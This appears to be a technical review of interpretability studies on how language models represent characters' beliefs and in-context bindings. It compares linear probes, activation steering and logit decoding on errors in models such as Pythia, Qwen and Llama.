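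The second label is hard for a linear probe to compute by itself, because "almond" matches Noor's belief only if she saw the swap, and "oat" only if she didn't. If a head encoded the type of milk and whether she saw the swap as two separate facts, a weighted sum could classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, or 75%. Accuracy above 80% therefore suggests that the model had already combined them, although choosing the best of about a thousand heads somewhat inflates the result.

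Mistral's own answers were much worse. It answered 95% of questions correctly when the character's belief was true but only 33% when it was false. These questions used different stories and a different format from the probe's statements, so the comparison does not show that the probe was right about the stories the model got wrong.

Zhu and colleagues also steered the heads while the model answered. Adding the probe direction for the character's belief did not help, and accuracy on false beliefs was 30%. Subtracting the direction for the actual truth raised it to 49%. A direction for "true for the character but false in reality" raised it to 66%, while accuracy on true beliefs fell to 85%. The share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly rose from 31% to 58%, so the steering did more than replace errors on false beliefs with errors on true ones.

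*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended the probing to 12 Llama 2 and Pythia models. Probes read the actual state almost perfectly from early layers, even in small models. The character's belief became readable only in the middle layers, with about 80% accuracy in Llama 2 13B and 60% in Pythia 12B. Inserting ten random tokens or an irrelevant statement lowered the accuracy of the belief probes but barely affected the probes for the actual state.

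Probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance, which rules out memorisation by the probe, but the probes could still have relied on a cue in the text, such as the words "does not see". Bortoletto and colleagues also steered the chat version of Llama 2 13B with the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers. Its accuracy rose from 56% to 94% on false beliefs and from 84% to 97% on true beliefs. The model apparently had the information needed for most of the answers, but the steering direction may represent "correct answer" in general rather than a character's perspective.

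A model's output can also show a mismatch between what it says a character knows and how it predicts she will act. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a story in which Mary picks up a can of crisps that, unknown to her, has gone mouldy. Models correctly answer that she is unaware of the mould, but often predict that she will report it instead of paying.

### Does word order explain the answers?

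The Noor story mentions the original milk before its replacement. A model could therefore pass the test by naming the first milk when the text contains "does not see" and the last one otherwise. The belief probes might depend on the same pattern.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models on 192 passages about a character who was present or absent when someone moved an object. To control for word order, they mentioned both locations twice in each passage and varied which came first and which came last. Fourteen models were still sensitive to whether the character was present, so word order can't explain all the successes, but the other 27 showed no reliable sensitivity. The best model was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people, and the models averaged 56.4%, not far above guessing. Both people and models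 were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks" than after "John looks in the".

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) used shorter texts, in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. The order of the painters was random. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed or gave answers that depended on the order, while three with about 7 billion solved the task in either order. When the researchers changed only which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99% of cases.

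This rules out naming the last colour, but the model can still succeed by finding the painter's name in the sentence about Carol and looking up that painter's colour. Neither of these ordinary retrievals requires a general understanding of what seeing something implies.

Altered stories test that understanding more directly. In a 2023 example by Tomer Ullman, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", but the bag is transparent and Sam can see inside. GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) attributes many such errors to poor knowledge of the physical world, because a model trained only on text has no experience of seeing through transparent objects. On this reading, the model can represent beliefs but infers the wrong one. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that a newer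 reasoning model called an altered story a "classic false belief task" and then got it wrong. That looks more like matching a familiar pattern, though the paper attributes the error to the need to visualise the scene.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

A photograph, like a belief, can be out of date. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) uses this similarity to test whether models have a mechanism specifically for beliefs. In one task, Alice sees a food truck and drives away before it moves. In another, someone photographs the truck before it moves. The third uses Python code, where `b = a.copy()` keeps a list's old contents when `a` changes later, but `b = a` does not.

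Patching the output of one attention head at a time at the last token in Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, revealed two groups of heads. The first group, mainly in layers 29 to 35, affected whether the model treated the belief, photograph or list as outdated. The second, mostly in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer. The first group was largely the same in all three tasks. Across all heads, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.87 with those for code and 0.76 with those for photographs.

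The signals were also partly interchangeable across tasks. Steering 22 of these heads with the "outdated" direction from photographs shifted answers about beliefs by 23 logits, compared with 21 for the direction from beliefs and 16 for the one from code. On the code task, directions from the other tasks had less than 40% of the effect of code's own direction. Sahin and colleagues suggest that this signal selects the old or the current state, which a lookback then retrieves.

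Word order could explain this result too. The outdated location always came first in the stories, so the heads might signal "first location". In the code, where the researchers could vary position separately, the heads' outputs mostly reflected whether the list was a copy. This rules out word order as the main explanation for the code, but not for the stories.

Steele and colleagues studied the same choice in texts that state both a belief and the truth, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They used distributed alignment search to find directions at the query position that determine whether the model reports the belief or the truth. Copying the "belief" directions from a text about another object in another colour made the model name the colour Anna believed every time, never the other text's colour. Removing those directions from ordinary runs of OLMo-2-7B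 lowered its accuracy on beliefs from 96% to 0%.

At the colour words, by contrast, the directions that control the colour worked almost equally well for belief and reality, yet a linear probe still distinguished the two perfectly. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model separates belief from reality when it chooses a colour at the query position, not in the stored colour itself. But the model still needs some way to find the believed colour, and it could be using the information the probe reads at the colour word as an address, which they did not test.

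A signal for "outdated" does not by itself identify whose belief is outdated. Sahin and colleagues' stories come from three templates, and each question is about one character and has two possible answers, so the model never has to distinguish Alice's outdated belief from a different one held by Bob. They cite much harder stories in which characters enter, leave, talk and move objects. On versions selected to be difficult, GPT-4o got 9% right and Llama-3.1-70B got none, but Sahin and colleagues have not yet tested what the same heads do in such stories.

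## When the answer is wrong, is the right binding still decodable?

Feng and colleagues deliberately made models give false answers and found true statements inside those models. Ordinary mistakes are a better test of whether a model can hold the right binding and still answer wrongly.

In an early attempt, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024, *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*) gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B lists of 100 pairs of random strings and asked for the partner of one string. At some layer, a linear probe at the query position could identify the requested pair's place in the list almost perfectly, while the models' own answers were less accurate. Lu and colleagues called this "know but don't tell". But the model still has to use that position to find the pair and copy out a long string without error, so the probe does not show that the answer itself was available. Two studies from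 2026 instead probe for the answer and score the probe on questions the model gets wrong.

### Eight pairs, 64 random tokens and a question

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) used prompts much like the box text, with nouns as the entities and tasks as their attributes. Each prompt lists eight pairs such as "garden: paint" (my illustration), drawn from 47 nouns and 25 action words. The list is followed by 64 random tokens from the vocabulary and then "The task for garden is:". The model is right if the correct word has the highest logit among the 25 action words. The pairs are new in every prompt, so the task for "garden" can't be learned in advance.

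The researchers ran 600 prompts on each of 16 models (410 million to 14 billion parameters), and repeated this for three random seeds. They trained a probe for every layer on 200 prompts and used another 200 to choose the best layer, which was usually in the second half of the network. They then refitted that layer's probe on all 400 prompts and tested it on the remaining 200. The main measure is the probe's accuracy on the test prompts that the model got wrong. They had decided beforehand not to report it for models with fewer than 30 expected errors, which excluded the two most accurate models.

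All figures in the table are percentages, averaged over the three runs.

| Model | Model's accuracy | Probe, on the model's errors | Probe, asked about every noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.9 | not reported | 97.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 94.3 | not reported | 93.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 68.7 | 51.9 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| OPT-1.3B | 53.5 | 65.3 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.7 | 33.9 | 54.3 |
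| Pythia-2.8B | 37.4 | 52.9 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.6 | 21.8 | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 27.3 | 13.8 | 21.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 25.9 | 63.9 | 71.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 23.0 | 33.7 | 37.9 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 22.9 | 15.0 | 23.5 |
| Pythia-1B | 22.6 | 23.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 20.4 | 29.5 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17.3 | 8.6 | 15.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 10.9 | 7.7 | 10.9 |

With eight tasks in the prompt, the present-set baseline is 12.5%. Across the 14 models, the probe beat it by an average of 19.6 percentage points (95% interval 10.1 to 29.6), so it identified the right task on about a third of the errors. Results varied widely between models. In Pythia-1.4B and OPT-1.3B, the probe found the right task on nearly two-thirds of the errors, while in four models it was within a few points of the baseline or below it.

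The last column is the query-entity control, which changes only the noun in the question. The probes beat 12.5% in 15 of the 16 models, by 37.1 points on average, so they do more than detect which tasks are present.

This control covers all prompts, though, while the main result concerns only errors. Looking only at errors can raise the accuracy of a probe that ignores the question. For example, if a model always got the last four pairs right and the first four wrong, a probe that always named the first task would be right on a quarter of the errors. A probe that ignores the question is right on at most 12.5% of all prompts, so its accuracy on errors is at most 12.5% divided by the model's error rate. For Pythia-1.4B this limit is 17%, and the probe achieved 64%. By my calculation, the probe's accuracy exceeds the limit for nine of the 14 models. It does not for Qwen2.5-7B, where the limit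 is 29% and the probe's accuracy is 28%.

The last column can be compared with the model's own accuracy because both cover right and wrong answers. In Pythia-1.4B, the probe was right almost three times as often as the model. In six models, four of them from the Qwen family, the probe was right less often than the model. A linear probe therefore misses some of the information those six models use, so when one of them answers wrongly and the probe also fails, that is only weak evidence that the binding was absent.

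A separate implementation, with four pairs and no random tokens, gave a similar result on eight further models. The probe was right on 47% to 80% of the models' errors, compared with a baseline of 25%. The figure depends heavily on the prompts and the procedure. A follow-up, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), reports another implementation in which a probe on Pythia-1.4B was right on 95.3% of the model's errors, compared with a baseline of 16.7%. The model answered 61% of all the prompts in that implementation correctly, so they were evidently easier for it.

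Among the 14 models, the more accurate ones tended to have more errors that the probe could correct (a rank correlation of 0.63). Ravulapalli and colleagues suggest that the near-perfect models might have the most, but those models made too few errors to check this.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

If the probe reads "paint" and the model answers "send", at least one of them is wrong. Ravulapalli and colleagues turned this into a score for each answer:

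c = p if the probe and the model agree, and c = −p if they disagree

Here p is the probe's confidence in its prediction. A confident probe that contradicts the model gives a score near −1. The researchers then used the AUROC to measure how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

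The simplest baseline is the model's confidence, measured as the gap between its two highest logits. The disagreement score improved on this baseline by 0.079 on average (interval 0.036 to 0.126) and did better in 13 of the 16 models. The probe's confidence alone, without the sign, improved on it by only 0.003. This makes sense because the probe can be confident and right when the model is wrong.

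The advantage is smaller over stronger baselines. It was 0.065 over sampling 16 answers and measuring how often the most common one appears. It was 0.025 over the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, with an interval that includes zero. Entropy needs no probe, labelled data or access to activations, so it may be the better choice for detecting errors on this task.

A frozen probe kept its advantage over the model's own confidence when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the filler text or the amount of interference. The gain averaged 0.100 across these changes in six models. In OLMoE-1B-7B, however, the probe's score did worse than the model's confidence when they made two changes at once.

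### Steering towards the decoded answer

The probe also supplies a target for steering, and unlike the model's confidence it specifies what the answer should have been. Ravulapalli and colleagues first averaged the training vectors for each task word, which gives one mean vector μ per word. When the probe and the model disagreed on a new prompt, they changed the vector h at the query position to

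h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · (μ_probe − μ_model) / ‖μ_probe − μ_model‖

and ran the remaining layers. The change points from the model's answer to the probe's, and with α = 0.5 it is half as long as the vector itself. When the two agree, nothing changes. The method never uses the correct answer for the prompt it is steering.

These prompts had six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like filler, and both the probe and the model chose among the six tasks present. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 16.8 percentage points on average (interval 6.6 to 28.0). The table's last three columns give the share of errors corrected by steering towards the probe's answer, in a random direction of the same length, and towards the correct answer.

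| Model | Accuracy before | After | Right answers kept | Errors corrected: probe | Random | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 93% | 67% | 8% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% | 79% | 65% | 7% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 89% | 63% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 79% | 29% | 6% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 64% | 31% | 5% | 94% |
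| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 86% | 10% | 2% | 18% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 97% | 38% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 94% | 52% | 18% | 100% |

The method makes some correct answers wrong, because the probe is sometimes wrong when the model is right. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 36% of its correct answers and gained overall only because it had so many errors to correct. In the two most accurate models, the gains and losses almost cancel out. Steering towards the correct answer cannot make a correct answer wrong, because the change is zero whenever the model is already right.

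Pushing in a random direction corrects few errors, so the direction of the push matters, not just its size. Pushing toward the correct answer shows how much this layer can influence the output when the target is right, which is very little in DeepSeek-Coder. Increasing the strength did not help that model either. It kept only 67% of its correct answers when the strength was doubled and 46% when it was quadrupled.

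The last column gives a reason to doubt that the model already held the right binding and that steering only helped the model use it. Steering towards the probe's answer and steering towards the correct answer are the same operation whenever the probe is right, so any difference between their results comes from errors where the probe was wrong. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the difference is 63% of all errors, so on at least that share, steering produced the correct answer although the probe could not find it. Steering this strong can therefore insert an answer as well as help the model use one it already held.

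Ravulapalli and Chadha found an even clearer case in training checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. They used a similar method, with directions taken from the probe's weights.

| Training step | Errors | Corrected: probe's answer | Random direction | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 56 | 12 | 239 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 174 | 21 | 241 |

At step 8,000, steering towards the correct answer already worked on 80% of the errors, almost as often as at the end of training. But steering towards the probe's answer worked on only 19%, and overall accuracy fell from 25.5% to 23.8%. In at least 183 of the corrected errors, the probe had named the wrong task. Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore do not treat successful steering as evidence that the unmodified model uses the same direction. They also found no sign that the fully trained model's final vector contained more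 information about the right answer than its logits did when the model made an error.

Steering also transferred poorly to other model families. In another implementation, with the layer and strength fixed in advance, steering corrected 25% to 59% of errors in four Pythia models but at most 19% in four small models from other families. Even steering toward the correct answer corrected only 13% to 38% of errors in those four small models. Ravulapalli and colleagues also cite two studies of other tasks, using other methods, in which steering could not correct errors that a probe had detected.

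### When a later line changes the pair

Besides pairs that never change, Ravulapalli and colleagues tested prompts in which a later instruction overwrites a pair, and prompts in which a pair applies only within a marked region. In Pythia-1.4B, the probe's accuracy on the model's errors was 31% for overwritten pairs and 28% for regional ones, close to the present-set baseline. Explaining the overwriting rule in the prompt did not help the model, which answered 22% of questions correctly with the rule and 25% without it. They conclude that the gap between probe and output depends on the kind of state, not on the task's difficulty.

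*When Context Changes* contradicts this as a general rule. In its dialogues, a user's preference changes several times, such as from one learning style to another, and the model has to give the latest value. When the models wrongly gave an old value, a linear probe on the final layer assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. For the averages to be this high, the probe must have been right on more than 60% of these errors.

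Shuffling the labels as a control in that study lowered the probability to between 3% and 6%. A probe that only detected which values the dialogue gives for the queried preference would also beat this control. But with two or more old values in the dialogue, such a probe would be right at most a third of the time. So the current value seems to be decodable.

The results most likely conflict because the models differ. Pythia-1.4B answered questions about overwritten pairs so badly that it may never have processed the update, leaving nothing for the probe to decode. The larger models could apparently process an update and still fail to give it in their answers. The dialogues are also closer to ordinary text than lists of pairs with random words, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of overwriting.

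### Not answering and answering wrongly

Ravulapalli and colleagues compared only the 25 action words. If the model's most likely next token was a full stop, they ignored it and took the best action word as the answer. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, separate these cases. One of their tasks has this form, with filler tokens after each of the two assignments:

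`KEY1 = [apple]` … `KEY2 = [banana]` … `What is KEY1? KEY1 = [`

In the other task, the text assigns three values in turn to one key, and the question asks for the first. In the main experiments, the filler repeats the wrong answer 12 times, which pushes the model away from the right one.

For each prompt, the researchers define a set C of about 50 possible answers. It contains the correct value V, its competitors, and other words to fill the set. If z(x) is the logit of token x, the two margins are

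GateGap = max z(v) for v in C − max z(x) for x outside C

ValueGap = z(V) − max z(v) for v in C other than V

A negative GateGap means the model does not answer with a candidate. If GateGap is positive but ValueGap is negative, the model answers with the wrong candidate. Suppose the correct answer, "apple", has a logit of 6, "banana" has 8, and the best token outside the candidate set has 7. GateGap is then 1 and ValueGap is −2, so the model answers "banana".

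In eight combinations of model and task, wrong candidates made up 54% to 100% of the errors. Karim and colleagues conclude that most failures are wrong candidates, but the share depends on the filler. When the filler repeated one meaningless token instead of the wrong answer, wrong candidates made up only 21% of Qwen2.5-3B's errors on the two-key task with 256 filler tokens, and 1% with 512. Most of its errors on those prompts contained no candidate at all.

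### What the final-layer probe found

In a separate run, the researchers probed Qwen2.5-3B at the query position, using the embeddings, layer 18 and layer 35 (the last layer). The table gives the probe's accuracy on wrong-candidate errors and the present-set baseline for each task.

| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy | Probe, layer 18 | Probe, layer 35 | Present-set baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
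| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 8.3% | 73.9% | 50% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 39.0% | 50% |
| One key, three values | 256 | 6.9% | 4.0% | 35.4% | 33% |
| One key, three values | 512 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33% |

According to their detailed protocol, Karim and colleagues split all 800 prompts in half, trained the probe on one half, and scored it on the wrong-candidate errors in the other. The 74% therefore comes from about 200 prompts that the probe had not seen. In one place they write instead that they trained the probe on the errors, which would be a worse method.

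The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. Karim and colleagues compare the probe with 2%, the accuracy of guessing among all 50 candidates, and describe 74% as 37 times better than chance. But the prompt assigns only two values, so a probe that detected those two and guessed between them would be right half the time. Only the result for two keys and 256 filler tokens is clearly above that 50% baseline, and the 39% at 512 tokens is below it. The 39% still shows that the vector retains something about the right word, but not that the model has bound the word to the key.

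Even the 74% is weak evidence of binding, because the question in the two-key task is always about KEY1. The correct value always comes first in the text, while the competing value comes second and appears repeatedly in the filler. A probe could learn to pick whichever word is present but rarer, without tracking which key it belongs to. Asking about KEY2 in the same texts would show whether it does, as the query-entity control did for the lists of eight pairs, but the study doesn't include this test.

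Karim and colleagues also express the gap as a ratio, which they call routing efficiency:

η = I(V;Y) / I(V;H)

H is the model's final vector, and Y is the candidate with the highest logit. The ratio compares how much Y reveals about the correct value with how much H does. For two keys and 256 filler tokens, they calculate that Y provides at least 0.45 nats of information about the correct value. Identifying one of 50 equally likely words takes 3.91 nats. The same formula gives 2.32 nats for the probe, though they treat this only as a rough guide because it uses errors alone. Since Y is a single word, the ratio can be low even if the full set of logits still identifies the correct value.

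### The same model in both studies

Both studies tested Qwen2.5-3B, which makes it easier to see how much their methods differ.

| | Ravulapalli and colleagues | Karim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Values in the prompt | 8 | 2 or 3 |
| Question | Any of the eight nouns | Always the first value |
| Filler | 64 random tokens | 256 or 512 tokens that repeat the wrong answer |
| Layer for Qwen2.5-3B | 32 or 33 of 36, chosen on separate data | The last, fixed in advance |
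| Baseline used | 12.5% | About 2% |
| Present-set baseline | 12.5% | 50% or 33% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-3B's errors | 21.8% | 12.4% to 73.9% |

I think the evidence from the lists of eight pairs is more convincing, despite the lower figure (22% against 74%), because of its query-entity control and stricter baseline. That evidence is strongest in models other than Qwen2.5-3B, such as Pythia-1.4B. For Qwen2.5-3B, neither study shows that the right binding survives in more than a minority of errors.

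The studies agree that the answer becomes readable late in Qwen2.5-3B, but in Pythia-1.4B the best layer for reading it was around the middle of the network. Qwen2.5-3B may still have had a record of the right answer at layer 18, despite the low accuracy there, because the query position might have held only a pointer to the value, as in the box task that Prakash and colleagues studied. The probe also had only about eight training prompts per candidate word.

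### Late attention and late feedforward blocks

Karim and colleagues used activation patching to find where the errors arise in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B. They paired prompts with the same keys and values, one with random filler, which the model answered correctly, and one with filler that repeated the wrong answer, which it got wrong. They then copied the output of one block at a time from the successful run into the failing one. For each run, they measured the correct value's logit minus its competitor's, and they scored each block by the fraction of the difference between the two runs that patching it closed.

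Several late attention blocks helped, and the best single block closed 18% of the difference in Qwen, 23% in Llama and 36% in Gemma. The last feedforward block made the result worse in Qwen (−20%) and Gemma (−19%), but helped slightly in Llama (7%). Karim and colleagues summarise this by saying that late attention restores the right binding and late feedforward blocks corrupt it.

The result for attention fits the idea that repeated decoys change what attention brings to the query position. The conclusion about feedforward blocks does not follow, because a negative score means that the block's output favoured the correct value more in the failing run than in the successful one. Perhaps these blocks weaken whichever answer is ahead, which would be the correct value in the successful run and its competitor in the failing one.

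### Restating the binding

A simpler way to correct these errors is to repeat the binding closer to the question. In another set of runs, with 400 prompts per condition, Karim and colleagues inserted a short statement of the correct binding after every 128 filler tokens. On the two-key task with 1,024 filler tokens, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers from 0 to 399. On the task with three values for one key, its accuracy rose from 0% to 76%.

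With 2,048 filler tokens, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 0% to 85% on the two-key task but only from 0% to 0.3% on the three-value task. Karim and colleagues attribute the small gain on the three-value task to the model no longer answering with one of the candidate values. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the average ValueGap was still negative after the restatements, meaning that the correct value typically ranked below another candidate.

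These repairs show that the models can answer correctly when the evidence is nearby. They show little about what information the models held beforehand, because the restatements supply the correct answer. The format of the restatements might also have helped. Karim and colleagues designed two controls to test this, one with irrelevant statements and one with the wrong binding, but report no results for either.

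Ravulapalli and colleagues restated the binding decoded by a probe before the question, without using the correct answer. This raised accuracy by 20.5 points on average in six models (interval 7.6 to 33.0). Restating a wrong task in the same format lowered accuracy in all 18 runs, by 9.6 points on average, so the content of the restatement matters. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which was already right 94% of the time, lost 5 points even with the probe's version.

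DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy gain, from 28% to 69%, is hard to explain because the probe in the main experiment decoded the right task for only 21% of the questions about that model's lists. The two sets of prompts must differ in some way that the paper does not describe, since Qwen2.5-7B scored 57% on one and 76% on the other even though they are supposed to have the same design.

Restating the current value works better in some models than in others. *When Context Changes* compared a reminder of the current value with a change to attention alone. In selected heads, this change raised the attention scores of tokens that held the current value and lowered those of tokens that held old values, by an amount adjusted to each prompt.

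| Model | Original accuracy | With a reminder | With redirected attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% | 99% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 98% | 81% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28% | 69% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 65% | 89% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47% | 83% | 92% |

Both methods depend on a program that already has the current value. But redirecting attention adds no text, so the model must get the value from where the user originally stated it, and the method's success shows that the value was still retrievable there. A probe at the query position tests whether that position held the value before the change, which redirecting attention does not require. A fixed adjustment was much less reliable, correcting 208 of 487 old-value errors in Qwen2.5-7B and only 13 of 491 in Qwen2.5-14B.

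## Is the right answer lost before the output, or outscored?

Suppose a probe decodes "pear" from the model's final vector while the model answers "apple". The information about the pear may never have reached the logits, or it may have reached them but "apple" still scored higher. Comparing the probe with the answer can't distinguish these explanations, because the answer shows only which logit was highest.

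### Informative scores, wrong choice

Ravulapalli and Chadha illustrate the problem using a model that chooses between two options, 0 and 1. Let Z be the correct option, with each equally likely. The final state R equals Z. The output layer gives option 0 a logit of 0 and option 1 a logit of Z − 2.

| Correct option Z | Final state R | Logits S | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, −2) | 0 (right) |
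| 1 | 1 | (0, −1) | 0 (wrong) |

The model always chooses option 0, so it is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe on R gives the right answer in all of these cases, but so does a decoder given only the logits, because a second logit of −1 always means that Z is 1. The information is therefore not lost between the state and the logits, and adding 1.5 to the second logit would make every answer correct.

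In general, if Ẑ is the option with the highest logit, then

H(Z|R) ≤ H(Z|S) ≤ H(Z|Ẑ)

where H(Z|R) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about Z that remains once R is known. This follows from the data processing inequality, because the model computes S from R and Ẑ from S. In the example, the three values are 0, 0 and 1 bit. The difference between the first two is I(Z;R|S), the information that the state has and the scores lack. The difference between the last two is what disappears when the model picks a winner. A probe that beats the model's answer shows that something disappears between R and Ẑ, but not at which of the two steps.

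This weakens Karim and colleagues' argument that their models did not use information they had. Their routing efficiency compares the final vector with the chosen candidate, so it is 0 in the example even though the logits identify Z perfectly. They write that a model whose output carries less information than a probe is "provably failing to use available information". The proof is sound, but it counts only a single word as the output.

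Even the best possible choice of answer discards information. If the evidence makes "pear" 60% likely in one text and 90% likely in another, the best answer is "pear" both times, so the answer doesn't show how strong the evidence was. An efficiency below 1 therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has a fault, in the last step or anywhere else.

The last step can lose information from the candidate answers' scores, but normally not from the full output. In Pythia-1.4B, the final vector has 2,048 entries, while a task with 25 possible answers uses only 25 logits, so many changes to the vector leave those 25 unchanged. These changes do affect the logits of other tokens in the vocabulary. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that the full set of next-token probabilities normally determines the final hidden state, up to a linear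 transformation.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of logits affects what a probe can recover from them. They showed models that accept images a scene of simple shapes and asked, for example, whether it contained a blue sphere. A linear probe on the best layer of Qwen3-VL-8B classified the object as large or small with 89% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 56% using only the logits for "yes" and "no", 81% using about 75 logits, and 87% using about 550.

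### Decoding the scores instead of the state

Given the inequality, a fairer test is to train one decoder on the final state and another on the candidates' logits. If the logits keep all the information the final state has about the answer, ideal decoders of the two will have the same expected log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability a decoder assigns to the right answer). If the state decoder does reliably better, the logits probably lack some of that information.

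Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this on Pythia-1.4B, early in training and at the end. Each prompt had six pairs, drawn from 25 tasks, and the wording differed between the training, validation and test prompts. In the table, a positive advantage would favour the state decoder.

| Training step | Model's errors | State decoder's advantage in log loss (95% interval) | Accuracy on errors: state | Accuracy on errors: logits |
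|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 232 | −1.811 (−2.053 to −1.564) | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| 143,000 | 193 | −0.007 (−0.179 to 0.162) | 14.0% | 18.1% |

At the end of training, the test detected no advantage for the state. It also detected none across all 250 test prompts, where the difference was 0.096 (interval −0.051 to 0.238).

This is weak evidence that the logits keep everything. Guessing among the six tasks in the prompt would be right 16.7% of the time, so on the late errors the state decoder did worse than guessing and the logit decoder did barely better. Neither decoder worked well on the new wording. If neither can recover the binding, comparing them reveals little about where it is.

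An ideal state decoder can't do worse than an ideal logit decoder, because it could calculate the logits itself. The state decoder's large deficit at step 1,000 must therefore come from how the researchers trained and tested the decoders. The decoders had only 20 training examples per task word, or 500 in total. By my count, the state decoder had to learn 51,225 parameters from these examples, and the logit decoder only 650. This difference could also hide a real advantage of the state over the logits at the end of training.

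*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a comparison that would reduce this handicap. It measures how much better a probe performs when trained on a baseline and the representation together than when trained on the baseline alone. In that study, the baseline was a word's initial vector. Ordinary probing had suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers of the text model RoBERTa, but conditional probing showed that the information not already in the initial vector lasts much longer. With the 25 logits as the baseline, the second decoder would only have to find what the logits lack.

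### How close the right answer comes

On the errors in the table, the right task had the second-highest logit in 12 of 232 cases at step 1,000 and in 43 of 193 at the end. The median gap between the highest logit and the right task's logit fell from 2.9 to 1.6, so the top answer was typically about 19 times as probable as the right task at step 1,000 and five times as probable at the end.

The right task moved closer to winning, but this could happen without binding. The late figure of 43 in 193, or 22%, is close to the 20% of cases in which the right task would come second if the winner were one of the six tasks in the prompt and the model ranked the other five at random. The model may only have learned to prefer words that appear in the prompt.

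Another set of 400 prompts is more informative because the probe worked much better on it. At the end of training, the probe identified the right task in 225 of the model's 272 errors. In 78 of those 225, the model gave the right task at least one sixth of the probability among the six tasks, which is an even share, so the right answer was in contention but was outscored.

In the other 147 it got less than that, but a low score can still be informative. In the two-option example, the right option gets only 27% of the probability on every error, yet it can still be identified perfectly from the logits.

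At the end of training, the right task also reached an even share in 35% of the errors where the probe was right, compared with 15% of those where it was wrong. At step 1,000, the figures were nearly equal (15% and 13%). This suggests that the logits come to reflect some of what the probe reads, though the probe was wrong in only 47 of the end-of-training errors.

This is compatible with an earlier study by Ravulapalli and colleagues, which found that a small change along the binding direction affects the output no less when the model is wrong than when it is right. The later layers are therefore still sensitive to that direction on the errors, but this doesn't explain why the wrong answer scores higher.

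Some errors in real models closely resemble the two-option example. In *RBCorr* (2026), Bhatt and Ivanova gave language models yes-or-no questions such as "Julie travelled to the park. Is Julie in the bedroom?" Llama 3.1 8B got 59% right. Bhatt and Ivanova calculated the average log-probability of each option over 100 other questions, half with the answer "yes", and subtracted it from that option's score. Accuracy rose by 28.9 points. The correction is the same for every question, so the scores must already have contained the information that distinguishes one question from another. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced a similar correction for GPT-3, estimating the bias from an empty input such as "N/A".

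However, a constant bias is not a general explanation. Correcting for it hardly changed Llama's accuracy on four-option questions, and a correction calculated for one model or prompt format worked for another in only about 10% of cases. A constant bias probably doesn't explain the errors on lists of pairs either. A logit decoder can learn to correct for such a bias, but the one above was right on only 18% of the late errors. That decoder was poorly trained, so this result is not conclusive.

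### During pretraining

Early in training, the output layer can fail to use information that is already in the state. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studied whether Pythia models choose a singular or plural verb to match the subject. A probe could detect the subject's number before the models' outputs reflected it. Applying the fully trained output layer to Pythia-1B's vectors from step 1,000 raised accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5%, so the vectors already held some of the information in a form that the early output layer did not use.

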